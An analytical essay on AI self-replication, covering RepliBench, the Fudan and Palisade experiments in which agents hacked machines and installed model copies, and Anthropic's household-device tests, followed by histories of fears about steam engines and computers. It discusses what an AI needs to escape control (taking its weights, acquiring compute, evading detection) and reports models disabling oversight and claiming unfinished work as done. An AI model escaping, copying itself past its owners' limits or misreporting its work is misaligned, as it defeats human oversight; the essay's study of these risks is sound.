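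A program that copies itself to avoid deletion can also make deletion more likely. People might leave a chess program running for years, but they would delete it if they caught it breaking into the neighbours' computers. If a program had a 2% chance of being deleted, attempting a copy that carried a 10% chance of being caught and wiped out would lower its chance of survival. Omohundro's argument gives many programs some reason to replicate but, as with the street lamp and its budget, it doesn't show that the reason is strong enough to act on.

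Laurent Orseau thought that backups and copies would make an AGI virtually immortal. He worried about how this would affect its behaviour, since a machine that is very hard to destroy can do whatever its goals require at little risk to itself. Peter Bentley had expected clever machines to stay out of the way of humans because humans are the ultimate killers. That expectation makes less sense if other copies keep running after one is destroyed.

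However, a backup is only a file until some computer runs it, and somebody owns that computer.

### Money, hardware, access and detection

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked out what a model would need to copy itself across the internet. UK AISI's *RepliBench* lists four abilities. The model has to obtain its own weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up the model. It also has to get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without people regaining control.

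The Morris worm was small and could run on the ordinary computers of its day. A large language model is much harder to copy unnoticed. Companies keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, where the model itself normally has no access to them. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine the AI broke into would be conspicuous. Each transfer would take at least thirteen minutes at one gigabit per second, and over two hours at a tenth of that speed. A large model also needs expensive chips that most computers don't have, and a provider that rents them out may ask for identification.

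All these barriers affect the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. The population of copies grows if this number stays above one and dies out if it stays below one. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases.

In a hypothetical outbreak, each copy has time to try 20 computers, 10% of them have both a weakness and suitable hardware, and a third of attempts on those computers succeed. Each copy then produces 0.67 new ones on average, so the outbreak dies out. If defenders take twice as long to notice, each copy can try 40 computers and produces 1.33 new ones, so the outbreak grows. Fairly small changes in security can therefore determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out, and a laboratory success rate alone can't show whether a model could spread in the world.

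### The claim from Fudan

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already passed this test. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems they had built on models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves. Those models were weaker than the best of the time. The researchers also said the systems could use copying to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of replicas, and warned that AIs might eventually form a species and collude against humans.

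A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), explained why other researchers had missed this. They had tested separate skills and found models lacking in planning and persistence, while the Fudan team tested the whole task.

But the task left out much of what makes replication difficult. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, later noted in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that earlier demonstrations had given the agent access to the target computer. Anyone can also download the two models, so there were no secret weights to steal. The agent mostly had to install software. It was impressive that a language model could do this alone in 2024, but system administrators do similar work every week and are not considered hard to control because of it.

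Another problem is that a model that copies itself when told to shows only that it can follow the instruction. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tried to avoid this by putting 21 AI agents in realistic working environments instead of directly telling them to replicate. It found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on context.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of the same sort, in which an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. In a newer version, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources. This is close to Omohundro's chess robot, because extra copies help the agent do its job. But a human engineer would probably start extra copies too. The behaviour is alarming only if the agent ignores limits its owners have set, so a test of the danger has to count those cases separately.

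### What the RepliBench scores mean

Unlike the Fudan team's study, *RepliBench* tests the steps of self-copying one at a time, but it makes many of them more realistic. It has 20 families of tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud provider, getting a model's weights past security measures, and setting up a copy that can then make another copy. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

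These scores measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so they make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A failed attempt has no consequences in a test, but outside one it might alert somebody.

The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency well, but they failed completely at faking an identity document and a matching selfie. UK AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, though it expected rapid improvement, including on the identity check. Some models also claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or refused to continue when they noticed the environment was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do.

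UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked progress on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves on those computers and staying there.

A model that scores 60% on the separate abilities could be much less likely to complete the whole sequence. If each of the four abilities worked 60% of the time, independently, the full sequence would work only 13% of the time. UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) used a different benchmark, *SOCK*, and also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, partly because models lost track of what they were doing.

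The absence of spontaneous attempts counts somewhat against Omohundro, but less than it seems. In its description of RepliBench, UK AISI cites other experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights out of human control to achieve a goal, and suggests that models may be limited more by ability than by inclination. The two findings are compatible if models rarely have goals that make copying worthwhile, which could change as people give them longer tasks.

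### Breaking in first

Palisade's May 2026 study answers the main objection to the Fudan work. Its agents had to break into another computer before they could install a model there. Palisade reports these results, except for the Claude Opus 4.6 figure, which comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

| Model | What it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
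| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not access their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a freely available model from Alibaba. In von Neumann's terms this isn't really self-reproduction, because the offspring is a different and often weaker machine. But Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre chip and could sometimes continue the process. Palisade showed a three-step chain in which each replica broke into a new computer and set up the next replica.

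Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly thought this was too gloomy. The researchers had planted the weaknesses for the models to find, and he compared such test environments to soft jelly. He expected the results to look far less scary in a real company with even moderate monitoring. The study also tested only whether models could replicate when told to, not whether they would do so without being told.

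O'Reilly's criticism is fair, but it applies more to the absolute numbers than to the trend. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than a year apart and were tested against the same soft targets. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can also break into a real company.

### Television boxes

The most recent experiments are about hardware. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that small models might be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

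Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, a somewhat dramatic investment newsletter, reports that Anthropic's researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them. The hardware can therefore cost as little as $825. But the model produced only 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a 500-word answer takes nearly half an hour, and working out how to break into another device could take days. People would have much longer to respond than they had in 1988, if someone was monitoring the TV boxes.

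In another experiment, a larger model, GLM-5.2, had to spread a smaller one through eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, and GLM-5.2 was copying the smaller model, not itself. Reuters reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole process. The spread of a small model, unaided, through real household devices has been predicted but not yet seen.

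Anthropic also tested something like the "Lamarckian" inheritance that worried Dyer. Successive copies of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware. A language model can pass on what it has learned with only a text file, so each copy inherited notes about what its predecessors had tried.

It is less clear whether this leads to evolution. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can copy and mutate their own weights, and that selection then improves them. But selection also lowers their mutation rate. Unlike any organism, a language model can lower its rate to zero, which might stop its evolution. Hintze judged that a large model still could not replicate by teaching its offspring, for technical and economic reasons. Copying the model's file is easier, but exact copies do not evolve.

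### Does copying add a new danger?

Software can do harm just by copying itself, as the Morris worm did. But people have lived with worms for decades, and O'Reilly saw the new experiments largely as a continuation of that history. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, likewise considered the threat less novel than it seems. An AI that only copied itself would be a nuisance, perhaps a very expensive one.

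Replication can also be a sign that a model has other dangerous abilities, depending on how much of the work it does itself. If it only copies a downloadable model onto a computer it already controls, that is weak evidence of such abilities. A model that could steal guarded weights, pay for its own computers and hide for months would be dangerous even if it never made a copy, because each of those abilities is useful for other crimes. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own.

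Mostly, though, replication multiplies whatever harm a system would do anyway. A million copies of a skilled and unscrupulous hacker would be a catastrophe, whereas copying a harmless chess program that many times would just waste electricity. AI that doesn't copy itself isn't necessarily safe, because its owners can make as many copies as they can afford to run. OpenAI itself, for example, was running the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

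Escaped copies still differ in an important way from copies that a company makes, because the company can switch off its own. Anderson's ten people with pitchforks would have to find every escaped copy, or at least remove copies faster than they spread. For escaped copies, then, keeping a copy running unnoticed matters more than making one, and it was among the tasks that models did worst in UK AISI's tests.

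## Were people wrong to fear steam engines?

People who thought the warnings about AGI were overblown also pointed to history, citing the fear of steam engines as a false alarm. Any lesson from that example depends on what people feared about steam and whether it happened.

Some people thought travelling at speed would damage the body. Others expected the engines to blow up, or machines to take their work. Most of the stories people still tell are about the fear of speed, and those stories are the least reliable.

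### Would speed harm the body?

The most popular story is about Bavarian doctors, and Gizmodo Australia tells it as fact. In about 1835, when Germany's first steam railway was opening between Nuremberg and Fürth, the Royal Bavarian medical college supposedly called for a ban on steam travel because rapid motion would give passengers a mental illness called *delirium furiosum*. In the story, the college also warned that even watching a train go by could cause the illness, so the state should at least put up a six-foot fence on both sides of the track.

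Nobody has found this document. *Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994), a partly satirical article with serious footnotes, names Heinrich von Treitschke as the first historian to mention it. Treitschke, a Prussian, was making fun of southern Germans. Later historians cited him or each other, and Hitler repeated the story in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts. The historian Franz Feldhaus had expressed doubts as early as 1920. Several people then searched the Bavarian archives without success, and the transport archive in Nuremberg concluded that the report had never existed. The story may go back to a barber who also treated the sick and raged against the railway.

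Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, also calls the verdict a legend and describes what Bavarian experts wrote. In 1815 Joseph von Baader, an engineer who had trained as a doctor, applied for a patent on a system of iron roads, and three members of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences examined it. One thought it would work, though probably only in suitable districts. Another found parts of it clumsy but wanted the state to keep supporting it. The third listed its mechanical faults and objected to the cost, although he had not been asked to assess it. After trials on a 250-metre track in a palace park in 1826, a panel of officials concluded that railways would pay only in special cases. The panel was badly wrong about the economics, but none of the objections that Deutinger reports concerns health.

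The British equivalent is Dionysius Lardner, a popular science lecturer who supposedly said that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* repeats the claim, saying they would suffocate in tunnels. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* says there is no record that he held this opinion. Hooniverse is a car blog and so a weak source, but it is up to the people who quote Lardner to show where he said it.

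Lardner objected to Box Tunnel, on the Great Western Railway, which slopes at 1 in 100. He reportedly told a parliamentary hearing in the 1830s that a train whose brakes failed there would reach 120 miles an hour and break up, killing the passengers. The railway's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, replied that Lardner had left out friction and air resistance. But the figure is too high even without them. The tunnel is about 1.8 miles long, so it drops about 29 metres, and a train rolling through from rest without friction would come out at 54 miles an hour. To come out at 120, it would have to enter at 107, which no train of the time could do. Either Lardner miscalculated badly or his figures have been misreported since. In any case, he was worried about a crash, which is a reasonable concern on a railway.

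Lardner is also famous for a supposed proof that no steamship could cross the Atlantic. He is said to have told a scientific meeting in 1836 that people might as well talk of a voyage to the moon, though what he really said is still in dispute. The American politician Thomas Hart Benton told a version in which a scientist published a book proving the crossing impossible, and a steamer arrived just as the book came off the press. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* disputed Benton's version. According to Scientific American's *Scientific Papers*, somebody also used the story against sceptics of a new ship driven by hot air. The magazine was one of those sceptics, and had correctly predicted that such ships would never replace steamers.

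Some people were nervous about speed even before the railways. When the future Lord Campbell first took the coach from Scotland to London, somebody seriously advised him to rest for a day at York, because several passengers who had gone straight through at eight miles an hour had died of apoplexy.

Once there were trains, people could measure their effects on the body. Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* describes how a Dr Smith rode in all three classes and on the engine with a spirometer, which measures how much air a person breathes. After 73 series of experiments, he estimated that breathing increased by an average of about 150 cubic inches (two and a half litres) a minute in first class, 200 in second class and 250 on the engine. Passengers were therefore breathing somewhat more than usual, not suffocating.

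Trains did injure people when they stopped too suddenly in a crash, though their speed was otherwise harmless. Leyden reported one such case in 1878 in *Ein Fall von Rückenmarkserschütterung durch Eisenbahn-Unfall (Railway-Spine)*. Doctors called lasting pain and nervous trouble after an accident "railway spine".

### Would the engines explode?

People had reason to fear steam engines for about a century. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, described this history in her 1992 paper "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he thought it made explosions more likely. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard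 Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines anyway.

On 8 September 1803, the boiler of one of Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich. According to the historian Richard Hills, quoted in Yodaiken's *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy who knew how to work the engine had gone off to catch eels. A labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve, so the steam could not escape. Trevithick complained that Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, were spreading false accounts of the accident to do him "every engurey in their power". He had some reason to be suspicious, because Boulton and Watt sold the competing low-pressure engine, but their commercial interest did not mean they were wrong about the danger.

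American steamboats had the worst early safety record. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 of them exploded between 1816 and 1848, killing 2,562 people, about 11 per explosion, and injuring 2,097. The steam scalded some victims, and the blast threw others into the river, where they drowned.

Engineers knew a great deal about engines by then but very little about boilers. They fitted safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, yet the number of explosions kept rising. Crews had a reason to override the safety devices, because doing so got more work out of the engine. When a boiler burst, most people blamed the crew and hardly anyone blamed the designer.

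The American government paid for an investigation after the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people. It gave the money to the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the work. Between 1831 and 1836, the Institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further, contrary to the theory that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. A boiler could also explode without any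 sudden rise in pressure, they found.

Steamboats usually blew up at or near the dock, partly because a boat that stopped for passengers kept its fire burning to save time. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated bare metal until it weakened. Crews knew that low water was dangerous but not why. They were slow to find out, because the Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from it.

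### Did the laws work?

Britain's Parliament set up a committee on high-pressure steam in 1817. It recommended frequent boiler inspections, but no action followed. Alabama passed the first state law on steamboat inspections in 1826, by which time 41% of all the steamboats ever built had sunk or had some other serious accident, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Other states followed, but each state's law applied only to journeys inside that state, so these laws did little for boats on the Mississippi that crossed state lines.

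In Congress, Benton helped defeat a bill on boiler explosions. He said steamboat owners were nearly all men of the highest integrity, and that he had never had an accident because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he went aboard.

Congress finally passed a law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required boats to be inspected twice a year but did not say what inspectors should look for. An inspector's only income was the five dollars the owner paid him for each visit, so he had little reason to be strict. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

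The 1852 law was much tougher. It created a federal inspection service that could order repairs and license engineers, and it required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would crack or leak during the test instead of exploding.

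Langlois and colleagues tested whether these laws made any difference on the western rivers, using estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled each year. The table shows the average of their yearly rates for each of four periods. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
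| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The first row is the least reliable, because its death rate would be 238 without the unusually deadly year of 1830. Even so, steamboats were clearly becoming safer long before the government took effective action. Boilermakers and mechanics were making many small improvements, and ownership was passing from large groups of investors to single owners, who had more reason to supervise the crew.

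Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect once they allowed for the existing trend, despite the fall from 208 to 88. The 1852 law did have an effect. Their figures imply about 1,190 deaths in the eight years up to 1852 and 580 in the next eight, although traffic grew by 72%. In 1853 the explosion rate was 77% below what they forecast without the law, based on the earlier trend, and in 1860 it was 42% below. The law therefore seems to have brought forward considerable safety gains that would have come eventually.

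The "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped, may deserve some of the credit for the sudden fall in explosions. But the pump spread in the years just before 1852, so if it had caused the fall, the fall should probably have begun before the law did. The economists tested 1848 and 1850 as starting dates and found no sudden fall at either. They still suspected that the government had saved more lives by funding and publishing research than by making rules.

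The best argument that people exaggerated the danger is the death rate. At the rate for 1839 to 1852, somebody who travelled 1,000 miles by steamboat had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of dying in an explosion. This is roughly comparable to the risk of driving for much of the twentieth century, and stagecoaches were probably more dangerous. The figures leave out deaths from fires and from hitting sunken trees. It is also unclear whether Watt was right to blame high pressure in particular. Before 1832, low-pressure boilers on American steamboats had injured more people than high-pressure ones, but it is hard to say which was safer without knowing how many people travelled with each kind. Refusing to board a steamboat in 1845 was therefore perhaps too cautious, though it was reasonable to want the boiler tested.

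The law did not end the disasters. In April 1865, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi while it was carrying Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* gives an estimate of 1,500 to 1,900 dead, roughly three times the total for the eight years after the 1852 law. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.)

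The law also covered only steamboats. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the year before, killing 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had more of these explosions than any other kind of business. Britain enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, so an American was about fourteen times as likely to die this way.

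In March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued boiler rules two years later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for the whole country in 1915, more than a century after the 1803 boiler explosion at Greenwich.

### Would machines take people's work?

This fear was about machinery in general more than steam. Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites smashed machines in the Midlands and the north of England. Most of these machines were for knitting stockings or finishing cloth, and many were worked by hand. Many of the early cotton mills ran on water power.

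The steam-powered loom did destroy one large trade. Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850. Their pay had begun to fall before power looms were common, because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. Competition from the mills then made recovery impossible. Some of the weavers' children found work in the mills. Older weavers often carried on at home for less and less money.

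Economic historians disagree about how workers as a whole fared. Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. If both figures are right, the share of output that workers received fell by nearly a quarter. Charles Feinstein also found that wages grew very slowly, but Gregory Clark estimated faster growth. By Allen's figures, real wages then grew faster than output per worker from 1840 to 1900, rising 123% compared with 90%. He called the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s, when the pause was ending.

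Machines were only one reason for the pause. England's population doubled over those sixty years, and long wars with France made food expensive. The economy also created new jobs, so people who expected machines to leave most of the country permanently out of work were wrong. But wages rose too late to help a weaver who started work at the age of ten in 1790 and was sixty by 1840.

### What Leveson made of it

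Leveson did not find the history of steam reassuring, because she thought the software of 1992 was at about the same stage as early nineteenth-century boilers. Computer hardware had improved much faster than people's ability to write reliable programs, just as engines had improved faster than boilers. Researchers kept inventing new programming methods and seldom tested whether the old ones worked. Meanwhile, companies were putting computers in charge of aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical equipment, sometimes removing the mechanical safety devices that had protected people.

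Leveson's best example of a safety measure that rests on a misunderstanding, a modern counterpart of the lead plug, is having separate teams write the same program. Engineers had long protected hardware by installing three copies of a part and going with the majority, and aircraft makers applied the same idea to software. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together about three times in a million runs. But hardware wears out at random, whereas programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If a tenth of the failures happen on cases that defeat all three teams, the versions will fail together about once in 10,000 runs, more than thirty times as often. Leveson cited several experiments that cast doubt on the assumption of independence, but most computerised airliners still relied on the method.

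She recommended keeping things simple until people understood them better. A Canadian utility had just received a licence for a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its program had about 6,000 lines, and people could check it thoroughly. The system then under review for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines and several hundred processors. It also combined the emergency shutdown with the ordinary running of the plant, two functions that reactor designers had learned to keep separate.

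Leveson wanted to make dangerous technologies safer rather than ban them. She thought that Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison's against high-voltage electricity had achieved little more than delay. She preferred the approach of Elihu Thomson, another electrical inventor, who also considered high voltage dangerous but designed safety devices for it and argued that they would help to sell it. She was also wary of bad rules. Some people blamed Britain's strict regulations for its slow adoption of electricity, and a manufacturer who has met a poor standard may feel no duty to do more. She wanted standards that set out general criteria, and competent engineers who took personal responsibility for their work.

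Her account of the steamboat laws relies on a 1966 history by John Burke. Two years after her paper, Langlois and colleagues set out to correct that history and showed that unregulated steamboats were less out of control than Burke had suggested. This somewhat weakens the case for rules but hardly affects her main point, because they gave even more credit than she did to research into why boilers burst. Yodaiken made the same comparison between boilers and software in 1995, and ten years later he still thought software was at the stage boilers had been at before safety equipment.

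Leveson saw an important difference between boilers and computers. People learned about boilers largely from explosions that killed a few dozen people at a time. She thought computers would increasingly control systems that could destroy life and the environment on a large scale, where even a few accidents might be disastrous.

People were wrong to fear that the speed of steam travel would harm the body, though fewer experts seem to have believed this than people now suppose. The fear of job losses was mistaken for the country as a whole in the long run, but justified for hand-loom weavers. People were also right to fear boiler explosions, which remained a danger until investigators, mechanics and inspectors made boilers safer over the course of a century. That work is the main reason the fear looks quaint today.

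## Were people wrong to fear computers?

Unlike steam engines, which replaced muscle, computers seemed to do some of the work of the mind. In February 1946, in Philadelphia, the American army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton machine it had funded during the war to calculate the paths of shells. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then calculated a shell's 30-second flight in 20 seconds. Time's *ENIAC* called it the "latest and greatest mechanical brain".

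Burck (1964) listed three fears people had about computers in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune* magazine. Computers might throw so many people out of work that the free-enterprise system couldn't cope. They might become so intelligent that most people would be left with a humiliating role in the world. Or their neat answers might tempt people to stop making important decisions for themselves, including moral ones. Many people also came to worry about privacy, as governments and credit companies moved their files onto computers.

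### The giant brain in the newspapers

C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, blamed the press for much of this in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993). In *ENIAC* (1995), she looked more closely at 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. According to one headline, a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought faster than Einstein, and the *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC a mathematical Frankenstein. Photographs showed tiny people walking around a huge room of wires and switches, as if serving the machine.

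The engineers objected. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a high school student that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, so the country would need more trained mathematicians. The British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the London *Times* to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". The paper printed his letter, but the British press kept using the phrase.

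Martin's evidence shows what newspapers printed more clearly than what readers believed. She concentrated on headlines, and her clippings came from a court archive that included the personal papers of two computer inventors. Most of the headlines were more admiring than frightening. The comparison with brains came from scientists as well as journalists. Time reported that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, with "mingled alarm and triumph", saw an extraordinary resemblance between the newest machines and the human brain.

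The best early evidence of what readers believed is a survey that Robert S. Lee carried out for IBM. His interviewers questioned about 3,000 American adults in 1963, and he published the results in 1970. Lee looked for groups of statements that people tended to accept or reject together, and found two. One group described the computer as a beneficial tool, useful in science and the space programme, and the other described it as an "awesome thinking machine". The two beliefs were largely separate, so someone who valued computers as tools might or might not also find them uncanny.

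Martin lists some of the statements behind the second belief, including that computers can think like a human being, that they have no limits, that they are "strange and frightening", and that they make you feel that machines can be smarter than people. The first two were plainly false in 1963. The last was more reasonable, because a computer could already beat its programmer at checkers, so people who agreed with it had not necessarily been swayed by press coverage.

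Martin reports that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 still found a significant number of people who thought of computers as awesome thinking machines. People also had more practical worries. Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) found Australians concerned that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. Americans were sometimes calmer. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that only 25% of adults and 31% of young people thought computers were beyond a typical person's understanding. It also found that 80% of the adults thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, and that adults generally expected computers to create as many jobs as they eliminated.

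### Wiener's warning

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped found cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an article for *The New York Times* predicting that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the newspaper did not run it because the editor wanted to combine two drafts and Wiener refused.

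Wiener returned to the subject in a lecture in December 1959, which became an article in *Science* the following May, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The article began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People inferred that they could always interfere with a machine they had made. Wiener thought they might be able to in theory but still act too late, because a machine can finish a task long before anybody understands how it is doing it. He compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver has time to react.

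He also compared it to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves may still be unable to stand, because the brain gets no information about the body's position. Similarly, a machine's owner can have a working off switch but not know that it is time to press it.

In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that he is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The loss depends on how fast the factory works and how long the owner takes to notice. If it made 100,000 bottles a day and sold 60,000, it would have 7.2 million left over after 180 days. If it worked ten times as fast and sold no more, it would have that many left over in under eight days.

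The factory also does exactly what its owner requested. Wiener found the same problem in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. If people can't stop a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they must be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He worried most about war. Nobody could train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win the game by a strategy that would destroy the country.

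Wiener also made a weaker argument. Slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He therefore thought that as machines improved, they would come closer to dominating people, as the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted. But Wiener did not show that an intelligent machine would have wishes of its own before anyone gave it an order, as a human slave did.

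### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known checkers program of the time. *Science* printed his reply to Wiener, subtitled "A Refutation", in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main passage, which runs roughly like this:

1. Apart from an occasional malfunction, a machine follows the instructions that somebody has given it.
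2. Any intention it appears to have is the programmer's, or a subsidiary intention that it derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer supplied.
3. It can't do anything new until somebody has told it how to proceed.
4. It therefore has no will of its own, and nothing comes out that has not gone in.

Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion. Pat Hayes made much the same argument about fifty years later, when he told Kruel that machines would have no ambitions unless somebody built them in.

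According to Burck, Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules, change the way they changed them, and even design more powerful machines. He thought people would remain in charge because they would need even greater understanding to write such programs. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but guessed that somebody was about as likely to build one as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night.

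Burck supported this with an estimate that the parts for such a brain would cost over $1 quintillion. But by his own figures, ten billion cells at five cents each would cost $500 million, and an average of 100 connections per cell, at a cent each, would add $10 billion. The total of $10.5 billion is less than half of what the Apollo programme cost. Samuel's better reason was that nobody knew how to connect the parts.

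Samuel's reply answers Wiener's comparison to slaves well, but it doesn't answer his bottle factory example. The factory has no will, and its owner put in every instruction, but what he instructed it to do was not what he wanted. Samuel said that a machine's intentions are those of the programmer "as specified in advance", while Wiener was worried that what people specify can differ from what they mean. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also very close to the instrumental goals that Omohundro later warned about.

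### Did the checkers program do only what Samuel told it?

Wiener had used checkers programs as evidence, so Samuel's own program is a good test of both arguments. It looked ahead at possible moves and gave each resulting position a score. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces one side had and how freely they could move:

score = w₁ × piece advantage + w₂ × mobility + …

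The program learned in two ways, which the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls rote learning and generalization learning. In rote learning, it stored positions it had met along with their scores. In generalization learning, it changed the weights so that its first score for a position would be closer to the score it reached after searching further ahead.

In an invented example, move A gains a piece but loses three points of mobility, while move B gains no piece but adds two points. If a piece has a weight of 10 and mobility has a weight of 1, A scores 7 and B scores 2, so the program plays A. If practice raises the weight of mobility to 3, A scores 1 and B scores 6, so the program plays B, even though the programmer chose neither the new weight nor the move.

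In his 1959 paper on the program, Samuel said that it could learn to play better than he did in eight or ten hours of machine time. He had supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights were, in his words, "unknown and unspecified". Samuel gave the program a method for finding good weights but did not know the weights himself, so it is hard to accept that nothing came out that had not gone in.

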